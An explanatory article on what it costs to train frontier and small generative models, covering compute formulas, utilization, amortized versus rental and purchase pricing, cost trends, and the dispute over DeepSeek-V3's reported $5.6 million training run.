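# The cost of training frontier and small generative models, and what low-budget claims show

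## How generative models are trained and what the money pays for

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of examples. They include the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the image models behind generators such as Midjourney. The reported costs of making them vary widely. Hugging Face's *PRX Part 3* (March 2026) describes training a version of the image model PRX in 24 hours on 32 chips, for about $1,500 at $2 per chip per hour. Its developers judged the result "clearly usable", with some texture glitches and odd anatomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The finances of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI.

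The second figure is more than six million times the first, and both can be correct. The $1,500 paid for chip time in a single training run, while the $10 billion paid for all of a company's computing over three months, including answering customers' requests. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes the company's share prospectus as saying it needs computing to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models", so only some of the computing is for training.

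### Parameters, data and the training run

Nearly all generative models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes that turn an input into increasingly abstract patterns. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents its strength. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, and large models have billions of them. Before training, the parameters are random and the model's output is noise.

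Training replaces the random initial values of a network's parameters with useful ones. A program runs a batch of examples from the training data through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer, which is called the loss. The program then works backward through the layers to find whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the loss, and moves each one a little in that direction. A training run repeats this loop with new batches, often hundreds of thousands of times. Nobody writes the model's skills by hand, so a developer who wants a better model mostly has to pay for more repetitions, more parameters or better examples.

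Before a language model reads text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary needs its own parameters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes extending a model's vocabulary by 32,000 tokens. Each new token takes a row of 2,688 numbers in each of two tables, so the extension added 172 million parameters.

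In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next token. Given "the kettle is on the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. If that token is "stove", the loss is 3.9 when the model gave it a probability of 2%, and 0.7 when the model gave it 50%. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and developers can train on trillions of tokens from the internet, books and computer code. To predict such varied text well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

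Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training makes it usable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to predict them, with the same loss as in pre-training but far less data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, each gets a score, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

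The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates pre-training as highly intensive in data and computing, and post-training as moderately intensive in computing but highly intensive in labor, although artificially generated data is reducing the labor. Reinforcement learning also requires computing that pre-training does not, because the model must generate each response, token by token, before it can be scored.

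Image models usually learn by removing noise, a method known as diffusion. The program adds random noise to a captioned picture, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the picture completely. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption in numerical form, and estimates the clean picture. The loss is the difference between the estimate and the original. Some networks estimate the noise instead, which is roughly equivalent. The caption helps by narrowing down what the picture could be. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and a user's caption. The network estimates a clean picture, the program uses that estimate to remove some of the noise, and the two steps repeat until the image is clear.

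PRX works directly on pixels, whereas many image models work on a compressed version of the picture produced by a separate network. It cuts the picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and treats each square much as a language model treats a token. A 512 by 512 pixel picture gives 256 squares, and a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture gives 1,024. Doubling the width and height therefore takes at least four times as much computation per picture, so developers commonly train at low resolution first and raise it later.

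### How developers count the computation

The basic unit of this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP that it takes to train a model is its training compute. (Chip makers state the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to mix up.)

For most language models a short formula gives the training compute. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, derives it for the transformer, the network design behind most leading models. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two calculations of the same size in every layer. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's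 parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before needs for its own adjustment. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training cost therefore grows with model size multiplied by the amount of training data. Doubling either the number of parameters or the data doubles the compute, and doubling both quadruples it.

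The formula leaves out the transformer's attention step, which compares each token with the others in the passage. The computation for this step grows with the square of the passage's length. Its ratio to the rest of the computation is the passage's length in tokens divided by eight times the network's width (the count of numbers that represent each token). In a network about 8,000 wide, attention takes as much computation as everything else only when passages reach around 64,000 tokens. The simple formula is close enough for training on shorter passages.

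Chips never sustain their advertised speed for a whole run. They sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, and sometimes they break down. Utilization is the share of peak arithmetic speed that a run achieves. EleutherAI, a research group that has trained open language models, therefore calculates training compute as the number of chips times each chip's actual speed times the duration of the run. A worked exercise, *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, applies this formula to a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips, each with a peak of 4.59 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would take about 44 days at 40% utilization and less than 18 days at full speed.

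Developers often report the length of a run in GPU-hours instead. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common AI chips, and a GPU-hour is one chip used or rented for one hour. The PRX run took 32 × 24 = 768 GPU-hours, and the run in the Meta exercise would take about 9.5 million. A newer chip does more arithmetic in an hour than an older one. The price of a GPU-hour also varies, so two developers could train identical models on identical chips and report different costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic told investors that computing on short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals.

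### Mixture-of-experts models

The formula needs a correction for many recent language models. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters to process each token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes how this design replaces one large block of parameters in each layer with a set of parallel blocks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Such a model therefore has both a total parameter count and a smaller count of active parameters, which are those used for any one token.

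Training compute scales with the number of active parameters, which are those used for each token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* gives a count for a model with 31.7 billion parameters. Each of its 23 expert layers has 128 experts, from which a router picks six per token, and one larger expert that processes every token. The experts hold 29.8 billion parameters, but only 1.8 billion are used for each token. Adding the other parts of the network that are always on brings the active count to 3.3 billion. By the formula, training takes about 20 billion FLOP per token, compared with 190 billion for a dense model of the same total size. Some conventions also count the table that turns incoming tokens into numbers, which raises the active count to 3.75 billion.

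Mixture-of-experts models reduce cost by less than they reduce arithmetic. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the chips must still hold all the parameters in memory, including the inactive ones. When the experts are on different chips, sending tokens to them and back also adds network traffic. A headline such as "a 30-billion-parameter model for the price of a 3-billion one" is therefore roughly right about FLOP but understates the hardware needed.

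### What "frontier" and "small" mean

A frontier model is among the most capable in the world when it is released. "Frontier" describes capability, although people often use it as if it also meant the largest or most expensive model. "Small" is even looser and can refer to the number of parameters, the training compute, the budget or the level of capability. It is least confusing to use "small" for models with few parameters and "low-budget" for models that cost little to train.

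These measures often rise together, but not always. By the formula, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes more compute than training one with 70 billion on one trillion. Parameter count is also an unreliable guide to capability. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* it matches the quality of Meta's dense Llama 2 model with 70 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from model size alone. Budget is the least reliable guide to capability when a developer starts from a model that someone else has already trained, because the new training may cost very little while most of the resulting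 skill comes from the earlier run.

### What a developer pays for

A developer can buy chips or rent them. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. Forlini reports that the company is also arranging dedicated data centers, for which partners will secure the land, power and buildings. The hourly rental price covers both the hardware and its upkeep, which an owner pays for separately.

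| Item | What it covers | Usually in the hourly rental price? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI processors and their memory | Yes |
| Servers | The machines that house the chips, with ordinary processors and storage | Yes |
| Networking | Cables and switches that let thousands of chips work as one | Yes |
| Energy and buildings | Electricity, cooling, land and maintenance | Yes |
| Staff | The developer's own researchers and engineers | No |
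| Data | Collecting, cleaning, licensing, labeling or generating examples | No |

Epoch AI finds that servers, including their chips, make up the largest part of the cost of owning a large AI data center. The $1,500 budget for PRX covered only chip time, so it excludes the developers' salaries and the cost of making the datasets.

The bill can also be divided by how the chips are used, since the same chips serve several purposes. Some of the computing goes to experiments, in which researchers test designs, data mixtures and settings, usually on a smaller scale and often without success. Some goes to the final training run, which includes the pre-training and post-training that produce the released model. The rest goes to serving users, or inference.

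Outsiders can rarely see this division clearly. Epoch AI splits expenses into research and development computing, inference computing, staff and other costs for three developers with enough public data: Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. It could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs. Google's and Meta's spending is harder to break down because their chips also run other products, and Epoch AI gives only wide ranges for the computing their AI laboratories receive.

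Unlike the other uses, serving has no natural end. Reading or producing a token takes only a forward pass, which uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter, compared with 6 in training. Serving has therefore used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it processed in training. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer reach that point sooner.

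## How the cost of one training run is estimated

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders usually estimate it by working out how much computing the run took and then pricing it. This works well for many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because their developers often publish details of the run. When a developer keeps those details private, an estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

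### Two routes to training compute

One method estimates training compute from the model's design and data, using the rule of about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to 15 language models. One of them, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give an estimate 31 times too high. Qwen3-8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, took more compute than Trinity Large, about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

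Counting conventions can also cause errors. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods guide for its database of AI models, counts them as two, to match how chip makers usually state speed. If a developer runs the same data through the model several times, every pass adds to the total.

The other route starts from the hardware:

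training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed of one chip × utilization

Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, an early image model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on NVIDIA's V100. It didn't state the number format or the utilization, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and a utilization of 30%. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak speed and the utilization gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

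Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because estimating from hardware usually requires a guess at utilization, which it says is typically 30–50% for large runs. When a developer publishes enough information for both methods, the two estimates can be checked against each other.

### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into money with this formula:

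cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Dividing the training compute by the number of FLOP that one chip actually performs in an hour gives the GPU-hours. Multiplying the GPU-hours by the price per GPU-hour gives the cost of the run.

Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published so much about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense transformer with 405 billion parameters, pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. The model card, a fact sheet published with the model, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost about $62 million.

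These figures also give the utilization. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Meta trained in that format, according to *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes on the model. At full speed, the run would have taken 10.7 million GPU-hours. It took 30.84 million, so utilization was about 35%, which is within the typical range. Meta put utilization at about 40% during the main phase of pre-training. At that rate, the computation would have taken about 27 million GPU-hours, and the other 4 million or so probably went to interruptions and less efficient stages.

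A calculation like this can expose mistakes. The H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers, and using that speed would give a utilization of only 17%. The model card also lists 39.3 million GPU-hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1 combined. Using that total for the largest model gives a utilization of 27%, which is too low because some of those hours went to the smaller models.

### Amortized, rental and purchase cost

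The $62 million is a rental price, but Meta used its own cluster. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a cost estimate depends on the kind of price used. For leading training runs, it estimates the share of the hardware's value attributable to the run, the cost of renting the same chips, and the cost of buying the whole cluster.

The amortized cost is the share of the hardware's purchase price that an estimator charges to one run. A developer still has its chips when the run ends, but they are worth less, since newer chips do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the value of hardware falls as fast as the performance of new chips per dollar rises, by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip is then worth 72% of its original price after one year. For the run itself they used an approximation:

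amortized hardware cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10).

Cottier and colleagues included a chip's share of the server and network in its value. NVIDIA's A100, for example, sold for $15,000 in 2020. They multiplied this price by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the cables and switches between servers, which brought the total to about $31,000. If a run started a year after the purchase, the chip would be worth about $22,000, and each hour of training would reduce its value by about 82 cents. They then added the cost of electricity, assuming that NVIDIA chips draw 75% of their maximum power on average and allowing for cooling.

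Raising the assumed rate of depreciation from 0.14 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year increased the estimates by only 10% on average. With faster depreciation, a run uses up a larger share of the hardware's value, but the hardware is worth less when the run begins.

Rental cost is simpler to calculate. It is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price that a cloud provider charged at the time. Cottier and colleagues normally used the price for a three-year commitment, because large customers negotiate discounts from the list price. Even so, their rental estimates were about twice their amortized estimates on average. They consider rental prices a poor guide to the cost of an individual run when the developer owns its hardware or has a special deal with a provider. Developers of cheaper models often quote rental costs, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its V3 model.

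Purchase cost is the number of chips times the full price of each, including its share of the servers and network. It is usually ten to a hundred times the amortized cost, because a run lasts weeks or months and the hardware lasts for years. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, and that the amortized cost of the run was $40 million.

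For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI lists an amortized cost of $50 million, compared with the $62 million rental figure. Meta used 16,384 chips for the run. If each cost $40,000 with its share of the servers and network (an assumption for illustration), the cluster cost about $655 million to buy. Comparing one developer's rental cost with another's purchase cost can therefore show a tenfold difference even when the training runs are identical.

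Amortized cost best estimates what a run costs a company that will keep using its hardware. Rental cost is closer to what a newcomer would pay to repeat the run once. Purchase cost measures the capital a company needs to buy its own cluster. That amount has grown, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center now requires $38 billion up front.

### The trend up to 2023

Cottier and colleagues started from a database of 796 notable AI models and kept the 276 that had compute estimates and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. From these they selected the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models when they were released. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices, covering 24 kinds of chip.

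The amortized cost of training these models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, costs double about every nine months. Rental and purchase costs both grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. These similar rates make the trend more trustworthy than any single estimate, because an error that changes every model's estimated cost by the same factor does not change the growth rate.

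On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortized cost of a run. The rest of the servers accounted for 29%, networking for 17% and energy for 9%.

These shares leave out staff costs. To include them, Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They multiplied the compute of the final run by between 1.2 and 4 to cover experiments and failed attempts, and estimated pay from the lists of contributors in each model's paper. Pay for researchers and engineers made up 29–49% of the total, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. Much of the pay was equity, and without it the staff portion falls to 19–33%. The estimates of staff time are rough. For most of the models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that a listed contributor had spent between 5% and 80% of a full-time job on the project.

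The two most expensive runs in the sample were GPT-4, at $40 million, and Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. Gemini Ultra appears cheaper even though Epoch AI estimates that it took more than twice as much compute. This difference depends largely on an uncertain price for the TPUs Google used to train it. Google designs these chips itself and does not sell them, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues took a middle value between a TPU's estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable NVIDIA chip. For the TPU v4, this was about $5,200, between about $2,200 and about $12,100.

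Cottier and colleagues consider their amortized estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for runs on GPUs, and a factor of five for runs on TPUs. They could test their estimates against only two models. Based on Meta's training log, the cost of training OPT-175B works out to $1.98 million, at $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours. Their rental estimate was $1.5 million and their amortized estimate was $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open language model, they calculated a cost of about $1.2 million from the project's grant and the final run's share of its energy use. That is between their amortized estimate of $0.8 million and their rental estimate of $2 million.

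### The costliest runs since then

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, assuming costs grew 2.4 times a year from GPT-4. They also noted a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that a single run would cost close to $1 billion in 2024. The most expensive 2024 run in Epoch AI's table of amortized costs is Llama 3.1 405B, at $50 million.

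The most expensive training run in that table is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It cost about $500 million, well above the roughly $300 million that the trend implied for that date. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. At rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, that comes to about $490 million, and adding depreciation to the cost of power gives the same answer. The choice between rental and amortized cost therefore made little difference here, but the agreement does not confirm the total, because both calculations use the same number of GPU-hours. Epoch AI derived that number from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and from xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

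Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over 246 million GPU-hours, that implies a utilization of 57% with 16-bit numbers, which would be unusually high, or 29% with 8-bit numbers. Either xAI used the faster 8-bit format for much of the work, or at least one of the estimates is inaccurate.

As of December 2026, no public estimate of the cost of a training run is above $1 billion. Epoch AI's table has no entry later than Grok 4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest of Epoch AI's cost estimates over time, and in July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. If costs had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from Grok 4, a run would have reached $1 billion in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of 3.5 times a year, at which a run would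 have reached $1 billion at the start of 2026. The faster rate roughly matches the other trends on the page. The compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49, so costs would grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year (5 divided by 1.49).

Growth in single runs may have slowed. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT releases were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 broke that pattern in 2025. But the lack of a known billion-dollar run is weak evidence that none has happened. A company that spends nearly $10 billion on computing in three months, as Anthropic did in 2026, can afford one, and outsiders can't estimate the cost of a run whose size is secret. The forecast covered only publicly announced models, and it has not yet come true for those.

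### How errors multiply

The cost formula multiplies and divides uncertain numbers, so their errors compound. Denain and Wu, who studied two Chinese developers, assumed a utilization of 0.15 to 0.35 for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Suppose that Meta had published the compute for Llama 3.1 405B but not the GPU-hours. Those ranges would then give the following costs:

| Utilization | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $2.00 | Cost at $3.00 |
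|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 71 million | $107 million | $142 million | $213 million |
| 0.25 | 43 million | $64 million | $85 million | $128 million |
| 0.35 | 30 million | $46 million | $61 million | $91 million |

The highest figure is 4.7 times the lowest, although everyone agrees on the amount of arithmetic. The extremes are unlikely because both inputs would have to be at the edge of their range in the same direction. To account for this, Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of the inputs and looked at the spread of results, treating the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the errors in the two inputs are independent, the middle 80% of outcomes for Llama runs from about $57 million to $171 million, a factor of three.

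A published count of GPU-hours removes most of this uncertainty, which makes it more useful than a FLOP count for estimating a run's cost. Because this run is known to have used 30.84 million GPU-hours, the estimate no longer depends on utilization. Only the price per GPU-hour is uncertain, so the range narrows to between $46 million and $93 million.

### Why estimates for closed models are weaker

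Developers of many closed models do not publish the number of parameters or the amount of data or hardware, so Epoch AI has to estimate training compute indirectly. It did this for a mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a compute threshold in European law. Using models with known compute, it fitted a curve relating compute to score on each of several benchmarks. It then used each curve to estimate the compute that matched a closed model's score, and took the median of these estimates.

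Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the fit when estimating its compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 times the true amount. As training methods improve, newer models reach the same scores with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models will tend to overestimate the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI did not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which also gain capability from extra computing when they are used.

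Some compute estimates are themselves derived from reported costs. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to place its compute between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Converting such an estimate back into dollars would not give an independent estimate of the cost.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by their 90% confidence intervals. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Epoch AI cites its GPT-4 estimate as an example of a speculative one, because it inferred the hardware and duration from secondhand reports. The $40 million figure for GPT-4 is therefore much less certain than the $50 million figure for Llama 3.1 405B, although the two often appear side by side.

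### Reinforcement learning

The simple formula suits Llama 3.1 partly because Meta avoided complex reinforcement learning, which it considered less stable and harder to scale. Many later models depend on such reinforcement learning, which complicates both steps of the estimate.

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token applies when the training text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its responses first, which adds about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Each generated token therefore takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter if the developer trains the model on it, and about 2 if the developer discards the response. To estimate the total, an outsider needs to know how many responses the model generated and how many the developer used for training, but developers rarely publish either number.

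Utilization is a bigger problem. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch its parameters from memory for each one, so they spend much of their time waiting for data instead of doing arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text, but their appendix lists 1–10%.

If Meta had added a reinforcement learning stage with a tenth as many FLOP as Llama's pre-training, the stage would have cost about $6 million at $2 per GPU-hour and the actual run's 35% utilization. At 5% utilization, it would have taken 21 million GPU-hours and cost $43 million, adding more than two thirds to the training cost. Across the full range from 20% down to 1% utilization, the stage would have cost from $11 million to $213 million.

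## The cost of one run and the cost of developing a model

A final training run comes at the end of months of other work, on machines that may have cost far more than the run itself. People use the phrase "training cost" for at least four different amounts:

| Amount | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Chip time for the pre-training and post-training of the released model | What would it cost to repeat the run, for someone who already has the recipe? |
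| Development compute | The final run, experiments, data generation and unreleased models | How much computing did it take to arrive at the model? |
| Full development budget | Development compute, staff, data and other research expenses | How much money does the whole project need? |
| Hardware capital | The purchase price of the chips, servers and networks | How much must somebody invest before training can start? |

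The first three are expenses, and each includes the one above it. Hardware capital is an investment, and the price of chip time already includes a share of it. Adding the full purchase price to a development budget therefore counts some of the hardware cost twice.

Confusion between these amounts caused the best-known dispute about training costs, which concerned the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

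DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost was $5.576 million. *DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology news site heise, points out that the rental price is hypothetical. DeepSeek described the cluster as its own.

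Pre-training took nearly all the GPU-hours. Nathan Lambert of the research institute Ai2 reproduces the figures in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, so the full 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million, or about 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. Later stages of training took the other 124,000 GPU-hours.

These numbers are consistent with each other. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. That implies 35% utilization, measured against the H800's 16-bit speed, the same as in Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, so its utilization was lower if measured against that format's speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general cost formulas to V3's design and arrives at about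 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below the reported number. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. Outsiders cannot verify how many tokens DeepSeek used, but the arithmetic gives no reason to think the company understated the run.

The run was also cheap by the standards of the time. Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many GPU-hours. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of active parameters, since Llama has 405 billion, 11 times V3's 37 billion, and the two developers used similar amounts of data. Yet V3 did better than Llama on difficult tests of mathematics and programming. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that "it's now possible to train a frontier-class model", at least by the standards of 2024, for less than $6 million, which is a fair description of the final run.

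### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek said that its reported costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design and train again to see whether that part mattered. Much of the public discussion omitted this caveat.

Lambert estimates that pre-training experiments for V3 probably took two to four times the reported compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would be another $11 million to $22 million. Lambert based this on how laboratories usually work, because DeepSeek did not publish a count of its experiments. Developers commonly test ideas in thousands of runs on small models, with roughly 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, to waste less time on full-size runs that fail.

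Post-training needs experiments too. For Tülu 3, a set of open post-trained models, Lambert's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe. A figure like DeepSeek's would include only one of those runs. DeepSeek also trained V3 on artificial data from an early version of its reasoning model, R1, and the $5.6 million doesn't include the cost of developing that model either.

Lambert estimates DeepSeek's full operating budget at about $500 million a year, but warns that business costs in China are hard to judge from outside. Lambert puts the company's computing at hundreds of millions a year and the pay of the 139 technical authors listed in V3's technical report at more than $10 million. The $500 million covers everything DeepSeek did in a year, including work unrelated to V3.

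The largest figure in the dispute is for hardware. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. SemiAnalysis believes DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest were mostly H20s, a slower model for the Chinese market, and some of those were still on order. The total is 60,000 according to heise, which also counts 10,000 older A100s.

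These counts are much less certain than the GPU-hours of the run. Lambert cites other estimates of between 20,000 and 50,000 A100 equivalents. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and according to Patel and colleagues, the two companies shared their chips and used them for trading, serving users, research and training.

Patel and colleagues call the $6 million figure "wrong" as the cost of V3 and compare it to one item on a product's bill of materials. The comparison is apt, but DeepSeek never presented the figure as V3's full cost.

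### Comparing the run with the hardware bill

A $1.6 billion fleet can produce a $5.6 million run, so the almost 300-fold gap between the two figures doesn't show that DeepSeek hid the true cost. Spread over 60,000 chips, $1.6 billion is about $27,000 per chip, including servers. The V3 run used 2.788 million chip-hours, or 318 chip-years. If hardware loses 32% of its value a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues use in their amortized-cost formula, the run used up about $2.7 million of the hardware's value. H800s probably cost more than the average chip in the fleet, and at $40,000 each the figure would be $4.1 million. With electricity added, the total is a little below the rental figure, as amortized costs usually are.

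V3's final run used half a percent of the roughly 526 million GPU-hours that the fleet's 60,000 chips can supply in a year.

Comparing the cost of one developer's training run with the cost of another's cluster is also misleading. DeepSeek's V3 was roughly ten times cheaper than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B when the same kind of cost is compared. It was 11 times cheaper if both runs are priced at $2 per GPU-hour, and eight times cheaper if both clusters are priced at $40,000 per chip, which gives $82 million for DeepSeek's and an illustrative $655 million for Meta's. V3 appears more than 100 times cheaper only when the $5.6 million for DeepSeek's run is compared with the $655 million for Meta's cluster.

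Ignoring the hardware is just as misleading. A newcomer with $5.6 million could have rented 2,048 chips for two months in late 2024, but would not have known how to train V3 on them. DeepSeek knew because it had already paid for the experiments, and Lambert argues that V3 would not exist if the company had lacked plenty of spare computing for large-scale tests. The cost of the run therefore did not support some commentators' conclusion that the industry needed fewer chips.

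### Final runs at three companies

Lambert had to guess how much compute DeepSeek used for experiments. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, which include their total development compute. Denain and Wu, whose cost formula appeared in the previous section, used these filings to work out what share of that compute went to final training runs, and compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

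| Company | Spending period | Development compute | Share for final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The filings do not give the cost of the final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it. They took the training compute of each released model from Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars. They counted a base model's training only once if the company also released a fine-tuned version.

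A company pays for most of a model's development before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released in a period of the same length starting one quarter later. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025.

Denain and Wu's 50,000 random draws, described in the previous section, cover the uncertainty in utilization and chip prices. Each draw used the same utilization and price for all models, because they regard both as market-wide conditions. Separate draws for each model would have let errors cancel out and made the totals look more precise.

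MiniMax's result depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. The company published little about how it trained the model, and Denain and Wu could only place the cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is too low because the calculation leaves out Hailuo's final runs but still includes the experiments behind them, which Denain and Wu could not remove.

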